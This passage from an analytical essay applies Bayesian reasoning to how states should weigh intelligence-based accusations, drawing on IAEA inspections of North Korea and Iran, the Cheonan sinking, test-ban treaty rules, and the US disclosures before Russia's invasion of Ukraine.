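Failed accusations tend to end in a scene that people can describe, such as inspectors opening a container full of toys, but correct ones often don't. When Washington blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many security experts, including Schneier, doubted it. He writes in *Attributing the DNC Hacks to Russia* that he later became convinced, but his change of mind was much less memorable than the Yinhe search, and no inspection ever settled the matter. *Cyber Attrition* recounts that after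 American accusations over the 2015 theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, which holds files on US government employees, China called the speculation neither "responsible nor scientific". An exchange like that gives a neutral state no basis for counting the accusation as right or wrong.

Accused states also have good reason to keep publicizing an accuser's past failures. A year after the Al-Shifa strike, Sudan sent the Security Council a Washington Post article headlined "U.S. wasn't sure plant had nerve gas role" (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 August 1999 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*, 1999). Usually only the accuser has as much interest in publicizing its successes, and audiences discount its self-praise.

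A state that remembers a service's failures better than its successes can badly underestimate the service's accuracy. Suppose a service has made 100 accusations and 90 were right. If C remembers 80 percent of the failures but only 10 percent of the successes, it will recall eight failures and nine successes, and will think the service is right about half the time. C could correct for this by listing every public accusation over a fixed period before looking up how each one turned out. But even a full list could make the service look better than it is, because some false accusations never come to light when nobody inspects the site.

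Even with a perfect memory, C should learn more about A's honesty from a false accusation than from a true one, because an opportunist will also make true accusations that suit it. Passing up a useful false accusation is better evidence that A is honest than making a true one. Given the error rates above, each time A does this, the odds that it is honest more than double, but few people notice an accusation that A never made.

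### Agency, president or state

So far A has been a single sender with one reputation. But the United States has changed presidents and intelligence chiefs repeatedly since 1993, so a foreign government has to decide whose record to count.

In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published an assessment that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 presidential election and preferred Donald Trump. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, declassified documents and accused Obama administration officials of manufacturing that assessment. In one of the documents, Republican staff of the House intelligence committee argued that the evidence for Putin's preference was weak. In a review published earlier that month, the CIA had criticised the haste of the work and the high confidence attached to one judgement, but had not rejected the assessment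 as a whole. The Senate intelligence committee had found the assessment sound after a bipartisan inquiry.

Both the assessment and Gabbard's documents came from ODNI. If Gabbard's accusation is correct, the office published politicised intelligence in 2017, and if it is wrong, the office published a misleading case in 2025. A foreign ministry that can't tell which is true can still conclude that the office's name does not make a release trustworthy. The two accounts conflict only in part, because some of Gabbard's documents concerned whether Russia had altered the vote by hacking, and the 2017 assessment never claimed that it had.

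Gabbard's motive resembles those of other accusers. Trump had disputed the assessment for years, so her office would have had an incentive to attack it whether or not it was sound. The officials of 2017 faced the opposite suspicion, since they served a president whose party had just lost the election. A researcher recalls in Lawfare that two teams studied the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran false social-media accounts, and reached very similar conclusions. The accounts promoted Trump and attacked Hillary Clinton. This outside evidence supports the claim that a Russian operation favoured Trump, but it does not establish what Putin personally wanted.

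People often hold one accuser's past failure against a different accuser. In July 2016, when investigators blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, The Intercept (2016) cited the "Iraq debacle" as a warning against blind faith in experts. By then a different president was in office, and a private company, CrowdStrike, had been the first to blame Russian intelligence. The warning was sensible as general advice but weak as evidence about this hack, because the two cases had few people or methods in common.

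C can allow for turnover in its estimate. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a new president will bring in officials whose motives it knows nothing about, and it gives such officials even odds of being honest. When the new president takes office, C's estimate of the chance that the service is honest rises to 41 percent if it was 32 percent before, and falls to 62 percent if it was 74. A change of government therefore partly repairs the damage from past failures, but it also removes some of the credibility that earlier officials built up.

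How much to forgive a past error depends on its cause. If political pressure caused it, most of the blame should go to the leaders who applied that pressure. If the cause was weak collection or poor analysis, the blame belongs to the agency, which keeps most of its staff and methods after an election. The state as a whole is partly to blame if it keeps the rules that let officials with a stake in the outcome choose what to release. Beijing's habit of citing the Yinhe against later administrations is therefore reasonable only to the extent that those administrations rely on similar sources and rules.

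### What survey experiments have found

Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, tested how people in non-aligned countries respond to different accusers. In October 2024 they surveyed 6,742 people in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa. A control group read only that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other respondents also read that either the United States or the International Criminal Court had accused Russian leaders of war crimes.

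On average, the American accusation made respondents slightly less likely to believe that Russia was guilty. The effect came mainly from people with below-average trust in the United States. Their belief in Russian guilt fell by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale if they had been relatively convinced beforehand, and by 3.2 points if they had not. Among more trusting respondents, the effect was less than one point and could easily have been chance. The court's accusation had almost no effect on average. It raised belief by 2.8 points among people who trusted the court but had doubted Russia's guilt, though this result was not statistically significant by the usual test.

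Making the accusation lowered trust in the United States as a source by about 1.5 points, while making an identical one raised trust in the court by about 1.8 points.

Chaudoin and Lim explain such reactions with a model in which people count how often a source has been right and wrong. An accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by the number of right claims divided by the number of wrong ones. Someone who had counted three right and seven wrong would lower a 20 percent estimate of guilt to about 10 percent. But this assumes that a source which is usually wrong is more likely to accuse a state when it is innocent than when it is guilty. If a rival would make the accusation whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Distrust alone therefore justifies ignoring an accusation, but not treating it as evidence of innocence.

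The experiment tested bare accusations, with no photographs or intercepts for respondents to judge, and the effects were small. It measured trust in "the United States" as a whole, so it cannot separate a president's reputation from an agency's. A foreign ministry with its own analysts may respond differently, though ministers in these countries still have to consider what voters will accept.

American audiences also have doubts about their own intelligence services. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2022) report two survey experiments on how the US public judges claims about who carried out a cyberattack. Both Democrats and Republicans responded much more favourably when independent experts evaluated a claim than when the intelligence community did. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey that varied how sure the accuser was.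 Its 2,025 participants chose how to retaliate in scenarios where, for example, intelligence sources were 70 percent certain that China was responsible.

The court's advantage in the foreign experiment is larger than a simple count of past claims would predict. Trust in the court rose even among respondents who had doubted Russia's guilt, who should have trusted it less for contradicting them. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people may have assumed the court had weighed evidence under a legal procedure before making its claim. The survey described no such procedure, so respondents would have had to assume it on their own.

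## How checking by an outside body changes what states believe

Chaudoin and Lim's survey did not describe the court's procedure, but a foreign ministry can look up an international inspectorate's rules and judge its findings accordingly.

Suppose the states in the running example set up an inspectorate, and A shows it the whole secret file on the laboratory in B. As before, A has a strong file in 60 percent of guilty cases and 3 percent of innocent ones. If the inspectors call the file strong and C trusts them completely, C's confidence that B is guilty rises from 20 to 83 percent, as it would if C had read the file itself. When A refused to show the file to anyone, C's confidence was at most 20 percent.

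A good forgery could still fool someone who only reads the file, so inspectors learn more by visiting the laboratory. Suppose they would find traces of the forbidden training run 70 percent of the time if it took place, and 2 percent of the time if it did not. Finding traces would have a likelihood ratio of 35 and raise C's confidence that the run took place from 20 to 90 percent, even if C gave A's file no weight. The inspectors would use A's intelligence only to decide where to look. If they found nothing, C's confidence would fall to 7 percent, so an accuser with a doubtful case has reason to avoid an inspection.

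Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, writes that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and test the allegation.

C should also accept weaker evidence for an inspection than for a halt. If a needless visit is a third as bad as leaving a real violation uninspected, C should vote for a visit whenever its confidence exceeds 25 percent. If C starts at 20 percent, evidence with a ratio of 1.33 would bring it to that threshold. The self-interested accusation, with a ratio of 1.25, would fall just short, but even modest evidence would be enough.

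Inspectors have reason to be careful because they work with the same governments year after year, and a false finding in one country could make others refuse to cooperate. C therefore has reason to think that inspectors seldom accuse the innocent, though less so where nobody could expose a mistake.

Inspectors can also earn trust by rejecting a powerful member's claims. Hibbs (2012) recalls in *Intel Inside* that in 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), concluded that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. If an independent agency would reject such a claim 80 percent of the time and a compliant one 10 percent of the time, a government that had thought the two equally likely should then have raised its estimate of the chance that the agency was independent to 89 percent.

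### Why a state might share secrets with inspectors

An inspectorate can vet intelligence only if states are willing to share it. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, say that a state faces a "disclosure dilemma" when it would gain by exposing a violation but would suffer if others adapted to what it revealed. Germany faced this dilemma in the 1990s, when it released drone photographs of killing sites in the former Yugoslavia and Serbian leaders responded by having the mass graves destroyed.

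A tearline omits the details that would convince outsiders. A state that shares those details only with friends may not reach enough governments. Carnegie and Carson, in a draft of their theory chapter, imagine Washington trusting Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but needing the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that receives the secret material, checks it and publishes only its conclusions. They compare such bodies to bank vaults, while other scholars had compared them to conveyor belts that spread information among members. The body needs secure storage and a reputation for unbiased technical work. When the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, American officials gave it intelligence that helped indict Slobodan Milošević.

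Sharing intelligence with an outside body can be worthwhile even if its security is imperfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The organisation still kept the information from everyone else.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the argument on the IAEA by collecting new data on intelligence that states had given the agency and analysing all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their book extends the study to war crimes, trade and investment, comparing organisations before and after they changed their secrecy rules. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*,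 the book draws on data about 106 organisations, almost half of which have some procedure for handling sensitive information.

The increase in sharing supports the theory more directly than the fall in suspected facilities does. The IAEA's reforms followed the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme and the end of the Cold War, and the agency gained much better laboratory methods at about the same time. Any of these changes could have discouraged secret nuclear work. Neither result measures whether a rival government believed the agency's findings. More sharing would help inspectors find violations even if the accused state's friends rejected every report.

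### What a rival cannot check

A rival may reject a report because it cannot see what the inspectors saw. B's friends have to ask whether the inspectors would have backed A whatever the file contained. Under the earlier figures for strong files, this doubt has a large effect.

| Chance that inspectors would back A regardless | Likelihood ratio of their endorsement | Reader's confidence, starting from 20 percent |
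|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 83 percent |
| 2 percent | 12 | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 | 56 percent |
| 30 percent | 2.2 | 36 percent |

An ally of A might put the doubt at 2 percent and an ally of B at 30 percent. They could start with the same prior, read the same report and still reach opposite decisions about a halt. The inspectors cannot settle the argument by publishing the file, because they promised A they wouldn't publish it.

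If inspectors collected physical evidence and gave B part of each sample to test, B would no longer have to worry that they had simply repeated A's claims. B would then have to explain a result from its own laboratory. It could still suspect that A had planted the material, and in that case the test would not help.

States can also influence an honest inspectorate by choosing which secrets to share. *Briefly Noted* reports Carnegie and Carson's finding that the United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other state does, which has led to more scrutiny of Iran than of Pakistan. The comparison exaggerates the effect, since Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has far fewer rights there. Selective sharing is still a real problem, because if a state reports its rivals' violations but never its friends', every finding against a rival may be correct while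 the full list gives a false picture of who cheats.

Confidential information held by inspectors can leak to the state under inspection or to its rivals. OODA Loop's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* relays a claim by Middle Eastern intelligence officials that confidential IAEA documents circulated among Iranian officials between 2004 and 2006. If so, Iran could have prepared its answers before inspectors arrived. In 2025 Iran alleged that the IAEA had shared details of Iranian nuclear research facilities with Israel and the United States, according to Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025). Both charges come from interested parties, but even unproven they can discourage cooperation, because a state that accuses another fears for its sources and the accused state fears that inspectors will help someone choose bombing targets.

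### Satellite pictures in a closed session, 1993

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It reported a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and found that the declared plutonium did not match the declared waste. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that the two were like gloves from different pairs (IAEA 1993). The analyses indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and had not declared all of it, but could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

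North Korea had allowed the sampling. Demetrius Perricos, then an IAEA inspector, says in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the country did not realise how much the agency's new techniques could reveal.

The agency then took an interest in intelligence about two sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. One was a building that agency officials had visited in September 1992, when their hosts told them it had a single storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that suggested nuclear waste storage. At the other site, pictures from that autumn showed that the road had gone, there were new trees, and earth covered what looked like a waste store. That site's layout resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the agency already knew.

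On 9 February 1993 the agency asked for access to both sites, and North Korea replied that they were military. When the agency's 35-member Board of Governors met later that month, the secretariat showed it the pictures in closed session. Perricos recalls that until then the board had only held discussions and heard statements, and had never been shown evidence about one country.

On 25 February the board called on North Korea to grant access. It did this without a vote, so even China, North Korea's ally, let the request go forward. Perricos thought the pictures of the waste site disappearing under earth and trees were enough to persuade the governors.

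The pictures probably persuaded the governors because the agency had already found in its own samples that the waste and the plutonium did not match. A government that distrusted American satellites still had to explain that mismatch. Blix could also say that his officials had visited another location in September, found nothing nuclear there and dropped it. An agency that wanted to accuse North Korea regardless would have had less reason to clear a site. The governors also had to decide only whether inspectors should look, which required much less certainty than finding North Korea guilty.

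On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find it in non-compliance and refer the matter to the Security Council. Russia supported the resolution, while China and Libya opposed it. In May the Council called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, with 13 members in favour and China and Pakistan abstaining. China could have believed the pictures and still opposed putting pressure on its neighbour, so its changing position does not show that it had come to doubt them.

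North Korea never opened either site, as 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) recounts. Its refusal was only modest evidence against it. If a guilty state would refuse 95 percent of the time and an innocent one protecting military secrets would refuse 50 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, and a refusal raises a 20 percent prior probability of guilt to 32 percent. Blix had offered arrangements to protect legitimate military secrets, which made an innocent refusal less likely and should have raised that ratio.

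### From a stolen archive to uranium particles

Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran on the night of 31 January 2018 and took 55,000 pages of nuclear documents and 183 compact discs, according to FDD, a Washington institute critical of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The institute also reported that American and British intelligence officials considered the files genuine (FDD, 2019). But both countries are friendly to Israel, and most governments could not examine the originals.

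Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the archive that April, while President Trump was deciding whether to leave the nuclear deal, and Israel plainly wanted to influence that decision. Carnegie Endowment (2018) quotes Netanyahu telling Trump, "I'm sure you'll do the right thing". A sceptical government could reasonably have treated the presentation as political advocacy.

Some of the material could be checked on site. *How Mossad Stole Iran's Nuclear Playbook* (Israel Hayom, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said the documents named several sites of past secret nuclear work that Israel had not known about. In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about another warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran, which he said had held nuclear equipment and material.

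The IAEA's report that November did not mention the archive. The Algemeiner's *International Nuclear Agency Assailed for Ignoring Critical Israeli Intelligence* (2018) reports that an American think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, criticised the omission. But the agency would have added little by repeating Israel's claims before testing them. Its inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019 and found man-made uranium particles.

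In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more places, near Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for months, saying that allegations about past activities did not oblige it to respond. In June the board voted 25 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate. China and Russia voted against. Iran let the inspectors in during August and September, and they found man-made uranium particles at both sites.

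Iran called the information behind the requests fabricated. It later linked the particles at Marivan to an old mine, and in 2023 the agency said it had no further questions about that site for the time being. Iranian officials also suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated the places where inspectors found uranium.

The sabotage theory has some basis, since Israeli agents had already broken into one warehouse in Tehran. In the running example, suppose C sees a 5 percent chance that A would plant traces at an innocent laboratory. The likelihood ratio of a find then drops from 35 to about 10, and C's confidence drops from 90 to 72 percent. But saboteurs would have had to contaminate three separate places in Iran without being caught, and at two of them Iran had months of warning to look for tampering. Sabotage is therefore a much less plausible explanation for finds at all three places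 than for a find at one.

In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that three sites in Iran had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. This confirmed an important part of what Israel had claimed about the past, but did not show that Iran was building a weapon in 2018 or that the United States was wise to leave the nuclear deal. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China again voted against.

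### An international inquiry chosen by one side

The South Korean warship Cheonan broke in two and sank near the sea border with North Korea on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. South Korea led a joint inquiry that included experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and Canada contributed to the intelligence work. On 20 May the investigators announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship.

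The investigators had a good deal of physical evidence. The damage to the recovered hull pointed to an underwater explosion outside the ship. Five days before the announcement, a trawler had dredged up the propellers and motor of a torpedo, marked "No. 1" in Korean. The investigators said the parts matched drawings in a brochure North Korea had used to sell torpedoes abroad. They also cited intelligence that small North Korean submarines had left port two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after.

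North Korea denied involvement and offered to send its own team to examine the evidence. South Korea refused, comparing the offer to a suspect asking to inspect the crime scene. North Korea presented its case to the Security Council in June, but its experts had not handled the torpedo parts. Two Korean-born academics in the United States, Seung-Hun Lee and J. J. Suh, disputed the investigators' claim that white deposits on the ship and the torpedo came from an explosion.

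China said that it had no first-hand information and would make its own judgement, but it did not send experts to study the wreck. Its position is therefore hard to credit as a considered verdict on the evidence, and it had strong reasons to avoid a crisis on its border. Still, foreign participation did little to answer a Chinese official's doubts. South Korea had invited the experts and controlled the recovered material, and of the five foreign countries only Sweden was not a treaty ally of Washington.

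Russia sent a team to South Korea for about a week but never published the team's report. Russian press accounts said the team found parts of Seoul's case unconvincing, and the South Korean newspaper *Hankyoreh* published what it called a summary of the findings, which favoured a mine as the cause. If the summary was accurate, Russia had a technical reason for doubt. But by keeping the report secret, Moscow asked others to accept a conclusion they could not check, which it might have objected to in Seoul's case.

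On 9 July the Security Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out. It expressed concern at the investigators' findings and took note of North Korea's denial. China and Russia accepted a text that called the sinking an attack but refused to endorse the accusation against North Korea.

| | Yongbyon, 1993 | Iranian archive | Cheonan, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | The IAEA | The IAEA | South Korea |
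| New physical evidence | Samples of plutonium and waste, but none from the two disputed sites | Uranium particles from three sites | The hull and torpedo parts |
| How the accused could answer | Months of meetings; it could have opened the sites | Written replies and meetings; it eventually opened the sites | A denial and a briefing at the UN, but no access to the evidence |
| China and Russia | Both let the request for access pass; China opposed referral | Both opposed the resolutions of 2020 and 2025 | Neither endorsed the finding |

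The Cheonan investigators arguably had the most direct physical evidence, yet they did not persuade the Security Council to name a culprit. Physical evidence is less persuasive when the accuser's side collects it and the accused cannot examine it. If a government thought there was a 10 percent chance that torpedo parts would be planted even if North Korea were innocent, then finding them could be at most 10 times as likely if North Korea were guilty, however closely the parts matched the brochure.

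These cases can't prove that a more neutral inquiry would have persuaded China or Russia. Both opposed the resolutions on Iran even though the IAEA had chosen the inspectors, collected its own samples and given Iran years to reply. Their relations with Iran and the United States probably mattered more than how the inquiry was run. The votes of 2020 and 2025 suggest that outside checking has more effect on governments not firmly aligned with either side, although the many abstentions in 2025 show that it did not persuade all of them.

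### How the test-ban treaty admits intelligence

Negotiators of the 1996 test-ban treaty had to decide whether a state could use its own intelligence to request an inspection. They argued over national technical means, which are satellites, sensors and other monitoring tools that belong to a state rather than an international body.

China wanted requests for inspections to rest only on data from the treaty's international monitoring network, which all members would share. Only a few countries had advanced monitoring tools of their own, and China feared that they would use them selectively or as a cover for spying. The United States had the best tools and wanted to use them. It also wanted inspections to be easy to start, while China wanted them to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes.

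The final text was a compromise. A state may base its request on data from the monitoring network, on technical information from its own national means, or on both, provided it obtained the information in a way consistent with international law. At least 30 of the 51 council members, four more than a simple majority, must then vote for the inspection.

When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. The treaty text partly supports this position, since it admits only technical information in a request for an inspection. An accuser whose best evidence came from an informant would need a satellite picture or a seismic signal for its request, though the informant could still tell it where to look.

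The 30-vote rule makes neutral states important. An accuser with 20 dependable allies on the council would need ten more votes, and an abstention would hurt it as much as a vote against it. So the accuser has good reason to show those ten governments more than a tearline. But the council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, which leaves a ministry without its own seismologists little time to assess the evidence.

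The treaty also lets the council penalize a state whose inspection request it finds frivolous or abusive. The council can make the state pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections. These penalties make lying less attractive and should not apply to honest mistakes, though the council may hesitate to impose them on a powerful member.

Inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take place until the treaty enters into force, so no state could use it to demand a visit to Lop Nur after the United States accused China in 2026 of a secret nuclear test.

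### Russia's complaint about "intelligence-driven" inspections

Russia later had a similar dispute at the IAEA. After missing Iraq's secret programme before 1991, the agency had begun to rely less on its own routine inspections and more on information from elsewhere, including intelligence from member states. It called this approach "information-driven safeguards", but Hibbs reports that Russian diplomats preferred "intelligence-driven".

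Their objections grew after November 2011, when Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, drew partly on intelligence from member states to report that Iran appeared to have worked on nuclear weapons. Moscow worried that the agency could act on bad information and so give the United States and its allies a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had interests. In 2012 Russia challenged the agency's plans to extend the new approach and said that member states should formally approve them. Iran took up the argument, claiming to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries, and said that Western states wanted to use inspections to enter other countries' national security domain.

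Russia had its own interests to protect. Hibbs notes that it disliked how the IAEA handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. The United States had also surprised Russia in 2009 by revealing intelligence about a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordo. That intelligence was correct, so the episode was a poor reason to ignore later intelligence, but it would have reminded Moscow how much everyone else depended on what Washington chose to reveal.

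The technical part of Russia's complaint deserves more weight. Hibbs explains that when a state gives the agency photographs of suspected sites in another country, it degrades them first, which makes them harder to authenticate. Inspectors therefore may not see everything the accuser has. When C relies on their vetting of a file, it should ask whether they saw the originals or only a more detailed tearline.

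The critics could point to a leak in late 2012, when the Associated Press published a graph of calculations related to a nuclear explosion. The AP said the graph came from officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme. Those officials wanted to strengthen the case for stopping Iran. Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. By giving it to reporters, the officials bypassed the vetting that might have made it credible to other governments.

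The way Amano was elected made the suspicion easier to sustain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), he won his post in 2009 by a slim majority, with the support of Western and other advanced nuclear countries, while developing countries opposed him. That is a reason to scrutinise his judgement, but the uranium samples of 2019 and 2020 did not depend on his judgement. Amano died in office in July 2019, and his successor, Rafael Grossi, was in charge when the agency sampled the last two sites.

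The agency could answer part of Russia's objection without exposing anyone's sources by publishing how many tips it received each year, how many it dropped as unreliable, and how many led inspectors to physical evidence. If states learned that the agency rejected a third of the tips it got from the United States, they would have better reason to believe the rest.

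## Why an accused state may deny in public what it believes in private

Inspectors can take months to report, but an accused government usually answers a charge in a press statement long before then. If the charge concerns its own army or weapons, the government often already knows whether it is true. Other states can rarely learn the truth from its denial, because a guilty government has good reason to use the same words as an innocent one.

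### When denial pays

Suppose B's government knows that its laboratory crossed the trigger. Admitting this would bring penalties worth 10, such as a halt and lost trade. If B denies it and nobody ever proves the charge, B loses nothing. If proof does emerge, B loses the same 10 plus an extra amount e for having lied. Where q is the chance of proof, B does better to deny as long as

q(10 + e) < 10

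| Extra penalty e for a failed denial | Chance of proof above which B should admit |
|---|---|
| 0 | B never gains by admitting |
| 2 | 83 percent |
| 10 | 50 percent |
| 30 | 25 percent |

Governments expect each other to deny accusations, so being caught in a false denial probably adds little to the penalty for the act itself, and a guilty state will keep denying until proof is nearly certain. The Soviet Union did this in 1983, admitting that its fighter had shot down a Korean airliner only on the day the Security Council heard a recording of the pilot.

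If guilty and innocent states both always deny, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change C's confidence that B is guilty. A denial lowers that confidence only if the evidence is strong enough to make some guilty states confess, and only if B's government might ever confess. If C is 75 percent confident, and 40 percent of guilty states would have confessed by this stage, B's continued denial has a ratio of 0.6 and lowers C's confidence to 64 percent.

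Other states could make denial more informative by reducing what B would lose by confessing. If B lost 3 instead of 10 by admitting early, and e were 2, it would admit once the chance of proof passed 25 percent. But B would also risk less by breaking the agreement, and an innocent B that feared a wrongful finding might confess to limit its losses, as some defendants do when prosecutors offer a plea bargain.

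### What C can read besides the denial

C can learn more from an offer of access, if B makes it quickly. Suppose a guilty B would offer to open its laboratory within a day 5 percent of the time and an innocent B 40 percent of the time. A prompt offer then lowers C's estimate of the probability that B is guilty from 20 to 3 percent. If B waits a month, it has had time to delete the model, so a guilty B might make the offer 35 percent of the time. The offer then lowers C's estimate only to 18 percent.

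Counter-evidence helps C to the extent that outsiders can test it. They can investigate a claim that the laboratory's chips were training a weather model that month, but a bare statement that the charge is groundless gives them nothing to check. A guilty state is more likely to be exposed if it offers such details, so C should give a detailed rebuttal more weight than a bare one, and still more once someone has verified it.

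C can also watch what B does after the charge. According to Calabresi's account of the White House programme, Serbian troops began pulling back from the border with Kosovo in September 2023, within days of the United States releasing intelligence about their build-up. The withdrawal is consistent with Serbia knowing that the charge was accurate, but also with it wanting to calm a crisis, since European governments were pressing Belgrade and Britain had announced that it would send more troops.

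### Russia's denials before the invasion of Ukraine

The American and British disclosures of 2021 and 2022 are a severe test of these signs, because Moscow denied a plan that it then carried out. Biden sent William Burns, the CIA director, to Moscow to confront Vladimir Putin. Burns spoke to Putin by telephone in early November 2021 and left feeling that he had made no progress. To make their case publicly, American officials then found commercial satellite photographs of the troop concentrations that American spy satellites had already detected, added some details from secret briefings, and gave the material to *The Washington Post*, which published it on 3 December.

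The releases gradually moved from Russia's forces to its intentions. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* (Marleku, 2025) describes the sequence. The December reports described an offensive early in 2022 with about 175,000 troops. In January, British intelligence concluded that Moscow meant to install a pro-Russian government in Kyiv, and US intelligence found that Russia was sending saboteurs to eastern Ukraine to fabricate a pretext. The allegation about a staged propaganda film followed on 3 February.

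Russia denied throughout that it was preparing for war. On 15 February its defence ministry also announced that some units were returning to base, and Washington replied the next day that Russia had instead added up to 7,000 troops near the border. Outsiders could test the claim of a withdrawal, so a neutral government could have learned more from that exchange than from months of general denials.

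Several European allies accepted that the troops were there but doubted that Russia would invade. Harrington quotes a European diplomat who said in November 2021, "We don't see that there is intention on Putin's part so far." Photographs of tanks could not settle the question because they were consistent with either a bluff or an invasion. The evidence about Putin's intentions came from sources that Washington would not reveal.

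Marleku attributes much of the French and German scepticism to the American case for war in Iraq. The French and Swedes also had doubts that came from their own view of how likely Russia was to invade, rather than from Washington's record. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that his country's services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin saw it too. Sweden also misjudged Russia's intentions, which Marleku links to ingrained assumptions in its institutions.

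On 18 February an explosion shook Donetsk, in separatist eastern Ukraine, and local leaders called on Moscow to intervene. Calabresi treats this as the staged pretext Washington had predicted. The explosion matches the general warning better than it matches the claim about the film. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, told him the disclosures had delayed the invasion by at least a week. But Kirby was defending his own programme, and only Moscow could confirm the delay.

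### What Beijing did with the American briefings

Russia was the accused state, and Washington hoped China would restrain it. *U.S. officials repeatedly urged China to help avert war in Ukraine*, a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, relies on unnamed US officials and describes about six meetings over three months. At the first, in November 2021, White House officials told the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, that Russian forces, including armoured units, were gradually encircling Ukraine, and that sanctions on Russia would eventually hurt China too. Qin was sceptical and suspicious, and he gave the Americans the same rebuttals on 23 February, hours before the invasion.

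The same officials said that after one of the December exchanges, US agencies obtained intelligence that Beijing had shared the American information with Moscow. The Chinese had reportedly told the Russians that Washington was trying to sow discord and that China would not impede Russia's plans. An unnamed source gave a similar account in the South China Morning Post's *US sought China's help to avoid Ukraine invasion*, though that source may have been one of the officials who spoke to the Times. The State Department confirmed on the record only that it had briefed China. The Chinese embassy declined to discuss specific talks.

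The story that China relayed the intelligence to Russia is itself an American intelligence claim without published evidence, so a neutral reader should discount it like any other. Even if it is accurate, it is weak evidence of what Beijing believed. Beijing could have wanted to alert Moscow because it expected war, or it could have thought the Americans were making trouble and passed the information on to show its loyalty without losing anything. An accuser that briefs a close friend of the accused state should assume that the accused will hear everything. Washington lost little in this case, because Burns had already given Moscow the same information.

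A second report suggests that China knew of the invasion in advance. In March 2022 *The New York Times* reported that a Western intelligence service had collected information on an exchange in which Chinese officials asked Russia not to invade Ukraine before the end of the Beijing Winter Olympics. Officials who reviewed the intelligence considered it credible, but the services that received it interpreted it in different ways (Cyprus Mail, *China asked Russia to delay Ukraine invasion until after Olympics*, 2022). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the report "purely fake news" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022).

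China's conduct, however, suggests that Beijing did not expect a full-scale war. China had about 6,000 citizens in Ukraine and began to evacuate them only several days after the invasion. Suppose a government that expected such a war would leave its citizens there 40 percent of the time, and one that did not would leave them 95 percent of the time. An observer who had thought the two equally likely should then put the chance that Beijing expected a full-scale war at about 30 percent. The estimate can't go much lower, because even a government that expected war might have avoided an early evacuation that contradicted its public position. Beijing may also have expected a smaller operation, which would explain both the request about the Olympics and the late evacuation.

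### What being right changed

The invasion proved Washington right on the main point, but it was weaker evidence than it might seem against one of the allies' complaints, that the Americans always overreacted. A service that always warns of an invasion would also have been right in February 2022. If a careful service would have warned of a real invasion 90 percent of the time, and an alarmist one every time, an accurate warning makes it very slightly less likely that the service is careful.

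Accurate details were better evidence that a service was careful. The British claim about a change of government implied an attack on Kyiv, and Russian columns did drive on the city. Many European officials had expected at most an operation in the east. If a careful service would get such a detail right 80 percent of the time and an alarmist one 20 percent of the time, an ally that had thought the two equally likely should become 80 percent confident that the service is careful. The ally should not extend that confidence to every kind of claim, because American officials also feared that Kyiv would fall within days, and it did not.

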